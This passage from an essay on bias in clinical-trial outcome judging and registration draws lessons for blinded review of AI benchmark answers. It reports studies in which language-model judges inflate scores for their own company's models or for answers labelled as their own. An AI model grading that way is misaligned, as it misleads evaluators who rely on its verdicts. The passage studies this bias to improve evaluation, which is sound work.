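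*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, is harder to reconcile with the evidence of bias. It compared the treatment effects estimated in blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which combine trials on the same question. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the average ratio between the two was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). The degree of subjectivity made no clear difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for drug side effects across 858 trials.

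These studies compare different trials, with different patients and methods. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to have hidden the next patient's assignment from the staff enrolling patients. Researchers generally think that failing to hide it exaggerates benefits. That would make the unblinded trials look more biased, so it can't explain why MetaBLIND found no difference, though some other difference between the trials might. MetaBLIND also counted trials as unblinded if their methods remained unclear. If some of those trials did blind their assessors, the comparison would understate the effect of blinding, just as random errors make a drug's effect look smaller.

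Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that their method may have missed its effect. They recommend repeating the study and continuing to blind trials in the meantime. Hróbjartsson worked on MetaBLIND and the Cochrane review as well as his own research, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) later reviewed 47 studies of the question in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. Comparisons within the same trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) for unblinded assessors, a smaller bias than the 2012 review found. They rate this evidence as moderate certainty. The only between-trial comparison that adjusted for other differences gave 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), which they rate as very low certainty.

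Comparing blinded and unblinded verdicts on the same patients seems to give better evidence than comparing verdicts on different patients, because differences between patients can't explain the result. Unblinded assessors probably do favour new treatments when outcomes require judgement, but nobody can say by how much in a particular trial. An employee who regrades her own company's model on open-ended answers is like an unblinded assessor who strongly hopes the treatment works. Blinding makes no difference to a program that compares two numbers, so it matters only once a person reviews the program's verdicts.

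### RECORD and the second committee

The dispute over rosiglitazone began in 2007, when an analysis of 42 trials linked the drug to 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The RECORD trial, already under way, compared about 2,200 patients who took rosiglitazone alongside a standard diabetes drug with a similar number who took two standard drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* recounts that the final results showed almost no difference in deaths or hospital stays from heart and circulatory disease. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in the two groups, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone it was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), an interval too wide to show whether rosiglitazone raised the risk.

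RECORD's doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, but the committee that judged the events did not. At an FDA meeting in July 2010, advisers noted that the trial had recorded few events and worried that its staff had failed to report some or had processed them improperly. After regulators took rosiglitazone off the market in Europe and restricted it in the United States, the FDA required GSK to pay for a new review, which Duke carried out.

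The second committee's results were very close to the first's:

| Outcome | Original committee | Duke's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The committees disagreed much more about individual cases. They gave different causes for 52 (21%) of the 251 deaths that both had judged. Duke's doctors attributed 184 deaths to cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with 131 originally. If a patient with cancer died after a long gap in the records, the original committee tended to blame the cancer, while Duke's doctors tended to call the cause unknown. The trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular, so this tendency raised the number of cardiovascular deaths in both groups,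 and the comparison between them hardly changed.

Mahaffey and colleagues, who include members of RECORD's steering committee, reply to the critics that they found no evidence of systematic bias in how the trial processed the events reported to it. GSK funded the work and its staff reviewed the paper for accuracy, but no GSK employee judged any case, and Duke's committee completed its rulings before anyone compared them with the original ones.

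That answers the charge of improper processing fairly well, but it can't show that the hospitals reported every event. Duke tried to trace patients who had dropped out, but gained only 328 patient-years of follow-up out of a total of 25,833. The doctors also felt they had too little information to rule confidently on 35% of the events they reviewed. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many events went unreported and that they could not undo other biases from the trial's open design.

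The new review also left open the possibility that the drug causes heart attacks. Its confidence interval for heart attacks included an increase of up to 59%, despite the reassuring headline of Medical Xpress' *Re-analysis of diabetes drug finds no higher heart attack risk* (2013). Judging the same events again made the verdicts more trustworthy, but the interval was still wide because the trial was no larger.

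### EXCEL and the definition of a heart attack

People can also dispute a trial's result even when the committee applies its definition perfectly. The EXCEL trial assigned either stents or bypass surgery to 1,905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies blood to much of the heart. *NOBLE and EXCEL* reports that after three years, 15.4% of the stent patients and 14.7% of the surgery patients had died or had a stroke or heart attack. The investigators concluded that stents were no worse than surgery.

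Surgery patients had more of these events early on and fewer later. At 30 days, the rates were 4.9% with stents and 7.9% with surgery. The near-tie at three years depended partly on how many heart attacks the trial counted around the time of the procedure.

Counting heart attacks is difficult, because a heart procedure can release the proteins that doctors use to detect them. EXCEL used a definition under which a large enough rise in one of these proteins could count as a heart attack without symptoms, changes on a heart tracing or other supporting evidence. Critics object that an operation could raise the protein level without doing the patient lasting harm, so the rule might count too many heart attacks after surgery and make stents look better. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* says that the trial caused "a massive controversy" because its results changed with the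 definition.

In the trial's defence, *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction* explains that the researchers collected data for both this definition, which came from a society of heart specialists, and the more widely used universal definition. They chose the society's definition after it was released. The review calls that definition stringent and notes that it sets the same threshold for stents and surgery.

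Using the same threshold across treatments can still favor one of them, just as leaving out refusals for every AI model helps the model that refuses most often. The critics' preferred rules are also open to dispute. Cardiologists still disagree about which protein to measure, how large a rise affects survival and whether to require other evidence, according to *Effect of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction After Initial Revascularization With Left Main PCI*.

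Unlike EXCEL, the NOBLE trial did not count heart attacks around the procedure. It counted deaths, other heart attacks, strokes and repeat procedures, which affected 28% of stent patients and 19% of surgery patients, and concluded that stents had not matched surgery. The definition of a heart attack doesn't explain the whole contrast, because EXCEL's main result left out repeat procedures. Adding repeat procedures needed because of poor blood flow to the heart brought EXCEL's three-year figures to 23.1% with stents and 19.1% with surgery. Neither trial's result came from misjudging individual patients, so blinding the committees could not have resolved the disagreement.

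A trial that collects the data needed for two definitions of an outcome can at least publish both results, as Duke did for RECORD. The FDA's newer definitions added 14 heart attacks and four strokes, but the hazard ratio for the combined outcome moved only from 0.95 to 0.97. Readers can therefore reach the same conclusion whichever definition they prefer.

### The events that nobody reports

In many trials, the adjudication committee sees only the events that hospital staff suspect, so it can reject a heart attack that staff reported by mistake but never sees the file of a patient whose heart attack they missed.

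Kahan and colleagues calculate how much accuracy is lost when a committee reviews only the events that staff report. Suppose the staff wrongly report an event for 10% of the patients who didn't have one and miss 20% of the real events. A committee member makes each kind of error 5% of the time, independently of the staff. If the true difference between two treatments is 20 percentage points, the measured difference will be 14 points using the staff's verdicts alone, 18 if the committee member judges every patient, and about 15 if she judges only the staff's reports. In the last case, she removes nearly all the false events, but 24% of the real ones remain uncounted. Reviewing only suspected events works almost as well as reviewing everyone if the staff miss very few real events.

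Kahan and colleagues see a contradiction in the usual practice, which trusts staff to rule events out but not to confirm them. They suggest that staff send every case for adjudication except those that are definitely not events. Duke's wide search of the RECORD database followed similar logic. Duke also planned for a doctor to recheck a random 5% of the patients in whose records the coordinators had found nothing.

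Blinding the committee can't correct bias in which cases the staff report. In the earlier example of the useless drug, the staff recorded 95 real heart attacks in the placebo group and 80 in the drug group. Suppose they also reported ten false ones in each group, making 105 and 90. A perfect, blinded committee would remove all 20 false reports. The drug's apparent benefit would then rise from 14% to 16%, although the true benefit is zero. The same effect could explain Cochrane's ratio of 1.11 in the trials where unblinded staff supplied the cases. A ratio above 1 means that the committee's results favoured the new treatment more than the staff's did. The interval includes 1, so the difference could also be due to chance.

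A committee that reviews only reported heart attacks is doing a one-sided audit, like a benchmark audit that rechecks only failed tasks. It doesn't catch missed heart attacks, so those patients stay on record as having had none, just as a wrong answer the grader accepted stays on record as a pass.

The comparison with AI evaluation fails when a team wants to check for events that nobody reported. Duke sent hospitals 70 requests for more information about suspected heart attacks and strokes. It got no response to 31, and another 20 replies added nothing. The remaining 19 brought new data, which changed two rulings on heart attacks, one in each direction. Some of the research groups had disbanded years earlier. If a patient had a mild heart attack in 2005 and nobody recorded it, there was no file to send to a committee.

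A benchmark team can store every answer, usually with the full transcript, whether it passed or failed. It can give reviewers both passes and failures, hide which model wrote each answer, and have other people judge the same answers under a different definition. Teams that check only the failures usually do so to save time or money, not because the evidence about the passes is gone. Stored answers are of little use if the question itself was wrong, as on one of the FrontierMath problems, or if the verdict depended on a website that has since changed. In those cases, the team can run the model again if it is still available.

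## Does registering outcomes in advance stop researchers from switching them?

EXCEL's critics disliked the trial's definition of a heart attack, but they could see which definition it had used. Readers are worse off when researchers plan to judge a treatment by one outcome but report a different one without saying so. This practice, known as outcome switching, is one of the main problems that trial registration aims to expose.

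To register a trial, researchers enter its plan in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which records the date. Ideally, they do this before the first patient joins. The entry names a primary outcome, the trial's main result, and usually several secondary ones. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, reports that two large registries opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring advance registration for a trial to be considered for publication.

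### What counts as switching

Suppose a trial of a painkiller registers one primary outcome, the average pain score after 12 weeks. The researchers could switch it in several ways:

- Dropping it: the paper never mentions the 12-week pain score.
- Adding another: the paper's main result is sleep quality, which the registry entry did not list.
- Demoting it: the pain score becomes a secondary outcome, and a registered secondary outcome, such as days off work, takes its place.
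- Changing the measure: the paper reports how many patients had their pain cut in half.
- Changing the timing: the paper reports the pain scores after six weeks.

The review of 89 audits gives an example from a study that treated tremor with focused ultrasound. The registered primary outcome was a measure of safety, the severity of complications at the time of the procedure, but the published one was a measure of benefit, the improvement in hand tremor after three months.

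Switching matters because trials measure many outcomes. The median was 27 in one set of Danish trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one outcome, and the outcomes are unrelated, the chance that it looks better on at least one of 27 is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results still have far more than one chance of success.

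Changing an outcome's definition can have a similar effect even if its name stays the same. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratios ranged from 0.23 (a very large benefit) to 0.94 (almost none), and the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89.

### What the audits found

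The Danish trials come from a study that predates compulsory registration. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols, or detailed plans, of 102 trials that ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the published papers. Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in either document, 51 (62%) had a major mismatch between the two. None of those papers mentioned a change to the protocol.

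Among the trials with mismatches, Chan and colleagues found that 16 had switched towards statistically significant results and 14 away from them, while the rest were mixed or unclear. The bias was clearer in what the papers left out. The odds that a paper fully reported an outcome were more than twice as high if the result was significant. When the team asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said they had none, although their protocols and papers showed otherwise.

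Prieto and colleagues also cite a 2009 audit that compared papers with their registry entries and found different primary outcomes in 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%). The auditors could determine whether the change favoured statistically significant results in only 23 cases, and in 19 of those it did.

Later audits have mostly found similar rates. The 2023 review estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Individual audits vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. The drop from Chan's 62% is not good evidence that registration reduced discrepancies, because the studies covered different trials and used different methods. The review also found no sign that more recent audits report lower rates.

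Prieto and colleagues describe the most reassuring evidence, a review of 600 trials. The reviewers found a registry entry or protocol for only 123, but judged 110 of those to be free of this bias. Teams that leave a findable record may also be more careful, so this doesn't show that registration prevented the bias.

### Changes inside the registry

Researchers can usually edit a registry entry after the trial has begun. The registry keeps the old versions, but someone who looks only at the latest one may find that it matches the paper.

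In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined the full registry histories of a random sample of 292 trials at German university hospitals. They found that 161 (55%) had changed a primary outcome after the trial started. Many changes were small, such as a more exact description of the measurement, but 67 trials (23%) had added, dropped, promoted or demoted an outcome. In 41 of the 161 trials, the latest registry entry matched the paper, so an auditor who checked only that entry would have missed the change. Only two of the 161 papers disclosed a change.

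Audits from 2025 and 2026 show the same pattern. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry entries of 122 trials, but only nine between the last entry and the published trial report. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found that the published primary outcome differed from the one in the final registry entry in 8 of 45 trials (18%).

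*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry entries of 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), researchers had added, removed, reclassified or substantially redefined a primary outcome. Counting substantive changes to any outcome, primary or not, raises the number to 51 trials. In 50 of those, researchers recorded the change after they had finished collecting data for the primary outcome, and in 19 of the 50 they did so after publishing the paper. Some teams may have decided on the change earlier and been slow to update the registry, and some edits simply made a vague outcome clearer. But in 46 of the 51 trials, researchers didn't disclose the change anywhere, so readers had no explanation to judge. The sample is small and almost entirely American, so 48% is at best a rough guide to medicine as a whole.

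### COMPare and the replies

Most audits publish a percentage without trying to correct individual papers. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe an attempt to correct them. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry from that time. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, and sent the journal a short letter for publication if it didn't.

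| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The team wrote letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but this figure includes problems with secondary outcomes, so it can't be compared with the 31% from 2009. The New England Journal rejected every letter, yet it had the best record on primary outcomes. The Lancet published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. COMPare did not assess whether any of the discrepancies changed a trial's conclusions.

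Several editors and researchers defended the changes. The Annals editors wrote that plans can turn out to be wrong and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". Chan and colleagues also accept that a team may have to drop an outcome because it can't be measured in practice or new evidence shows that the measure is unreliable. But COMPare accepted every declared change, whatever the reason, and the papers declared only 14% of the outcomes they had added. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, 222 of 466 papers departed wholly or partly from their registered primary outcomes, and only four of those gave a specific reason. Some of the other 218 probably had good reasons too, but readers can't tell which.

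Another reply was that registry entries are often too vague or inaccurate to serve as a standard. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 13% of 413 registered trials had entries too vague to compare with the published paper, and 26% had published an outcome that clearly conflicted with the entry. Vagueness is a real problem, but it doesn't explain the clear conflicts, which were twice as common. JAMA's editors suggested that inaccurate entries were the responsibility of the people who run the registries. But researchers write their own entries, and a journal can ask them to explain a mismatch.

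The Annals editors also said they relied mainly on protocols, because researchers may not update the registry when a protocol changes. COMPare preferred protocols too, but it found a public protocol from before the trial started for only 29 of the 67 trials, and for none of the five in Annals. If a newer protocol has replaced the registered plan, readers need to see both documents and their dates.

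The researchers behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, gave a better answer. Goldacre and colleagues' companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers’ responses* (2019), quotes their reply that they had followed a detailed analysis plan, signed and published before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. If so, they could not have picked outcomes because the results favoured a particular drug. That largely answers the suspicion of bias, but it doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the paper. The trial's registry entry listed one set of outcomes in February 2015 and another in July, and neither matched the June protocol.

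Some of the criticism of COMPare's counting was fair. One research team objected that COMPare had counted each date on which they measured depression and anxiety as a separate outcome, which gave their BMJ paper 21 undeclared outcomes. Reporting only the most flattering date would be a serious problem, but a single decision about when to see patients can add many outcomes to the count. COMPare's average of 5.4 undeclared additions per trial is therefore a poor guide to how many separate decisions researchers made.

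The weakest replies concerned space and effort. JAMA and the New England Journal said they had no room to report every planned outcome, although the papers they published included unplanned ones. The New England Journal added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took COMPare's trained team one to seven hours per trial. When the journal's own editors tried it, they confused a blood test in the fourth week of treatment with one four weeks after treatment ended.

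Goldacre's team was classifying replies to its own criticism, so its judgements of those replies are not neutral. But it published its data sheets and correspondence, which let the people it criticised check the details. Their feedback revealed two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies the team had recorded.

### Changing a plan openly

To change a trial's outcomes without misleading anyone, researchers can write a protocol amendment giving the old and new wording, the date and the reason, and submit it to the ethics committee. They then update the registry and explain the change in the paper. Only two of the 102 Danish trials had formally amended a primary outcome.

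Researchers also write a statistical analysis plan, which sets out how they will calculate each result. This matters because they can keep the same outcome but switch the analysis. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the example of a team that plans to count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, but then publishes an analysis of only those who followed the treatment properly.

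The team should sign and date the plan before unblinding, which is when the people analysing the data learn which group received which treatment. Until then, the team can fix a poorly defined outcome without knowing which treatment the change will favour. The date offers less protection in an open trial such as RECORD, where doctors knew each patient's treatment throughout and could have formed an impression of the results. Prieto and colleagues recommend that a team revising its plan state whether it had already seen results by treatment group.

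COMPare followed this practice itself. At the end of the project, the team added two outcomes that were not in its protocol, and it identified both in its paper and gave the reasons.

### Who compares the plan with the paper?

A registry entry has little effect if nobody reads it. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022), 13 medical journals began, in random order, to give peer reviewers a sheet showing when researchers had registered a trial and with which primary outcomes. Among published trials, 27 of 68 (40%) reviewed with the sheet matched a clear outcome registered in advance, compared with 40 of 105 (38%) reviewed without it.

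After statistical adjustment, results appeared six percentage points worse with the sheet, but the interval ran from 27 points worse to 15 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. The test was also hard to pass, because a trial failed if its researchers had registered it late, which no reviewer can fix afterwards. Jones and colleagues describe giving reviewers information, but nobody had to resolve a mismatch before publication. Journals could assign one reviewer to compare the two documents. *Discrepancy review* reports a feasibility study of this idea.

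Registered reports go further than registration alone by giving researchers less reason to switch outcomes. Reviewers assess a study's question and methods before the results exist, and the journal then agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They no longer need a striking result to get published. The journal also already has the plan when the finished paper arrives, but someone still has to compare the two, and a vague plan would still leave the researchers room to choose. The equivalent for a benchmark would be for the leaderboard's operators to agree, before auditors read any transcripts, to publish the corrected scores.

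### What a scoring rule needs

A registered scoring rule has to be specific enough that a scoring decision could violate it. "Accept reasonable rounding" would permit almost any decision on the ferry task, but under "accept answers within 1% of the key", 12.5 passes when the key is 12.4. Researchers should also register which tasks count, how to treat refusals and timeouts, and whether the score is a model's average over several attempts or its best one. These details correspond to the measure, timing and method of calculation in a good trial registration.

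Somebody other than the authors then has to compare the registered rule with the published score, and must be able to hold up publication or attach a visible warning. This comparison should take less time than checking a trial. If the team has released its saved answers and grading code, an outsider can apply the rule and see whether it produces the published score. Rulings by people or language models are harder to reproduce, so the outsider would also need a record of those.

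The team also needs a public way to amend the rule. Each amendment should show the old and new wording side by side, with the date, the reason and who had already seen which scores. A page that shows only the current rule would have the same weakness as a registry entry without its history. Disclosing who had seen the scores matters even more for a benchmark than for a trial, because a benchmark team often discovers a faulty rule only by reading the answers it has just marked.

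## How would reviewers judge AI answers without knowing whose they are?

Even a precise scoring rule leaves some answers for people to judge, such as a memo about ferry delays or a proof with a small gap. Reviewers can judge these answers blind, much as clinical committees do. Several of the benchmark audits described earlier took some of the steps below, but none took all of them.

### Setting up the review

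Suppose an evaluator wants to check the scores of four models that have each attempted the same 1,000 tasks. A coordinator prepares the answers and keeps the only list of which model wrote which. She doesn't judge any answers herself. The review then has seven steps:

1. The coordinator picks 100 passes and 100 failures at random from each model's answers.
2. She replaces each model's name with a code. She also removes the original grades, dates and file names, and any line in which a model names itself or its maker. She tells the reviewers nothing about the release, such as which company is about to launch a model or how close the scores are.
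3. She shuffles all 800 answers together.
4. Two reviewers read each answer separately. Following written rules, each marks it right or wrong and notes the reason.
5. If they disagree, a third reviewer rules on the answer without seeing what the first two decided.
6. The coordinator measures how often the first two reviewers agreed.
7. She saves every ruling in a time-stamped file that nobody can edit. Only then does she match the codes to the models and calculate the scores.

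Hiding the first grades from reviewers works only if they receive passes as well as failures, since otherwise they would know that every answer had failed. The reviewers' rulings are locked in a file before unblinding because the team may be tempted to revisit a ruling that seemed harsh if the model it hoped would win comes second. The team can still reopen that ruling, but it has to report that it made the change after unblinding.

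Raw agreement between reviewers can mislead, because two people who mark almost everything right will often agree by chance. Evaluators therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of answers, and each marks 57% of them right. By chance alone they would agree on 0.57² + 0.43², or about 51%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

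The third reviewer may be needed often. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected three expert verdicts on each of 1,200 AI answers, mostly to business and finance questions. The questions were meant to have unambiguous answers, and the experts had a correct answer to compare with. They could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, and 14% ended with no consensus or with "not sure" as the most common verdict. The study left that 14% out of its experiments. Leaving such answers out of a benchmark would change its score, so the benchmark team needs a rule for them before the review begins.

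### From 200 rulings to a score

One of the four models passed 700 tasks and failed 300. The reviewers find that six of its 100 sampled passes are wrong and 20 of its 100 sampled failures are right. The coordinator can estimate the corrected score as

P(1 − w) + Fr

Here P and F are the shares of all answers that the grader passed and failed, w is the share of sampled passes that are wrong, and r is the share of sampled failures that are right. The result is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.718, or 71.8%. About 42 of the 700 passes are probably wrong, and about 60 of the 300 failures are probably right.

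Reviewers marked 114 of the 200 sampled answers right. Without weighting, that 57% would be a poor estimate of the model's score, because failures make up half of the sample but only 30% of all answers.

Another sample would have given a slightly different result. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(P²w(1 − w)/100 + F²r(1 − r)/100)

which comes to about 4 points, so the true score probably lies between 67.8% and 75.8%. This formula treats the 1,000 answers as if they were an endless supply. The reviewers have in fact read a seventh of the passes and a third of the failures, and a standard adjustment for this, the finite-population correction, cuts the margin to about 3.6 points.

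Auditing the failures alone would have given 76%, because 60 failures would become passes and all 700 original passes would stand. The audit gives good reason to doubt a claim of 76%, but it doesn't show that the automatic score of 70% was wrong, because that score is well inside the margin.

Reviewers would need to judge about 250 passes and 180 failures to bring the margin down to two points, counting the finite-population correction. The 200-answer audit is also too small to separate models that are two points apart. If a second model has similar error rates and gets the same audit, the margin on the gap between the two models is between five and six points.

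### Correcting a language-model judge

Evaluators can use the same calculation when the first grader is a language model. The corrected score above is the automatic score of 70%, minus 4.2 points for wrong passes, plus 6 points for wrong failures. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) analyse a general version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. It takes the average automatic verdict on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between verdicts, human minus automatic, on a small set. The sampled audit calculates this correction separately for passes and failures.

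Lee and colleagues sort the human-checked answers into truly right and truly wrong ones instead. They then solve the earlier equation for a grader's automatic score to find the true one:

corrected score = (raw score + s − 1) / (s + t − 1)

where t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and s is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the example, about 658 of 718 right answers passed and 240 of 282 wrong ones failed, so t is 0.916 and s is 0.851. The formula gives 71.8% again, as it should, because it uses the same rulings.

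The two methods give different results when an evaluator applies old error rates to a new model. Suppose a weaker model solves 40% of the tasks, and the grader passes its right and wrong answers at the same rates as the first model's. The weaker model's automatic score is about 46%. Because it gives more wrong answers, about 20% of the answers the grader passes are wrong, and only 6% of those it fails are right. An evaluator who used the first model's figures of 6% and 20% would wrongly raise the score to 54%. The formula from Lee and colleagues would recover the true 40%.

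But their formula also assumes that the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate for every model. This assumption fails if one model copies solutions or writes unusually persuasive nonsense. Sampling every model, as in the procedure above, is safer. The sampled audit is also easier to plan because, before the review starts, the coordinator knows which answers passed but not which are right.

Human labels are still the main expense. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 90% of right answers but rejects only 70% of wrong ones, and the model's raw score is 30%. Even with unlimited judged answers, the evaluator would need about 200 human-checked ones to get an interval less than ten points wide.

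Dorner and colleagues prove that if a grader agrees with the truth no more often than the model being tested answers correctly, any unbiased correction using the grader's verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In the example, the grader is right about 90% of the time and the model only 72%, so larger savings are possible. Without the grader's verdicts, reviewers would have to read about 480 randomly chosen answers to get a four-point margin, instead of 200. But if the model were right 95% of the time, the same grader could halve the number of labels at best.

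The correction is needed even when a judge has high agreement with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can put a model's score up to ten points too high or too low.

### Can reviewers recognise a model by its style?

Removing a model's name does little to blind reviewers if the writing still identifies the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

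Both wording and formatting gave clues to which model had written a response. A classifier trained on responses with the words in random order was still 88.9% accurate. With only formatting left, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "based on" and "according to".

A classifier trained on 10,000 samples per model is much better at recognising a model's style than a reviewer who has used a few chatbots. The results show that stylistic clues exist, but human reviewers may miss most of them. Recognition also depends on what the model has to write. *Beyond Via* (2026) studied academic abstracts that language models had polished and found less distinctive styles. It reports that its classifier picked the right model about 80% to 90% of the time from two candidates and about 60% from four. An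 answer that consists only of a number, such as "12.4", contains no style to recognise.

Blinding can also work when the source could in principle be identified. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten language models on a task that involved no writing. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, 30 times over. The models then scored all the choices, including their own, on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a set of choices 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate expected by chance. Yet judges that weren't told whose choices they were scoring showed no overall preference for their own, after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

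Chae and colleagues then told the judges that each set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to the sets labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. The sets were closely matched in quality, so the labels alone caused the gap. This is good evidence for removing names, at least with language-model judges, although planning a story is quite different from checking a proof.

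### Do language models favour their own answers?

A language model could review thousands of answers, but it may favour those from its own company. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had people and language models mark AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has a maximum of 42 points. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human marks overall, but it gave OpenAI models 41.3% more points than the human marks would justify. People gave OpenAI's o1-pro an average of 1.2 points, while o4-mini gave it 12.8. Another OpenAI judge, o3-mini, inflated every model's marks but did not favour OpenAI's models.

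A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so self-preference is easy to overstate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with more trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks only at the judge's mistakes, and tests whether a judge picks its own wrong answer more often than it picks a wrong answer from an equally capable model. A judge that errs only because it is uncertain about hard questions will make both mistakes equally often. Chae and colleagues cite research that attributes almost 90% of observed self-preference to such uncertainty.

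Choosing an AI judge from a company with no model in the comparison avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, including models from other companies. An evaluator can test for favouritism after unblinding. Dubois and colleagues show how to add a term to their statistical model for each pairing of grader and AI model, which separates a grader's general leniency from leniency toward a particular model. The same test works for human reviewers.

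### Rewriting answers and testing the blind

The coordinator could ask another language model to rewrite every answer in the same neutral style, but this may not hide which model wrote each one. When Sun and colleagues had a model paraphrase the responses, a classifier could still identify the source of 91.4% of them. When they had the responses translated into Chinese, the figure was 91.8%. Reducing each response to a one-paragraph summary lowered it to 58.1%, but reviewers would then be judging the summary instead of the answer.

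Rewriting can also change what the reviewer is supposed to judge. A rewriter might fill a gap in a proof, drop a warning or turn "12.45" into "about 12.4". On some tasks, presentation is part of the work. Converting a slide deck to plain text, for example, would remove the layout a client would see.

A lighter edit is safer. The coordinator can delete self-references, standard openings and closing offers of help, and put every file in the same format if formatting isn't being judged. She can keep the original so that anyone can check the edit. To test whether style affects the rulings, she can give some reviewers the original answer and others a rewritten version, then compare their rulings.

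She can also ask each reviewer, after ruling on an answer and before unblinding, to guess which model wrote it and explain the guess. With four models in equal numbers, a reviewer who judges 200 answers should guess about 50 right by luck, and anything up to about 62 would be consistent with chance. If the reviewer gets 120 right, the blinding has largely failed.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the ruling was biased, or even that the reviewer recognized the model's style, since they might have seen an excellent answer and named the model with the best reputation. Answers where the two reviewers guessed differently are more useful. If reviewers who believed an answer came from a certain company passed it more often than colleagues who read the same answer and believed otherwise, the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. The belief may have influenced their rulings, though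 some reviewers may have liked the answer first and chosen the company afterwards.

### How blind have existing reviews been?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the larger attempts at blinded human grading. It tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Experts from each occupation saw a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. For the main results on 220 tasks, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

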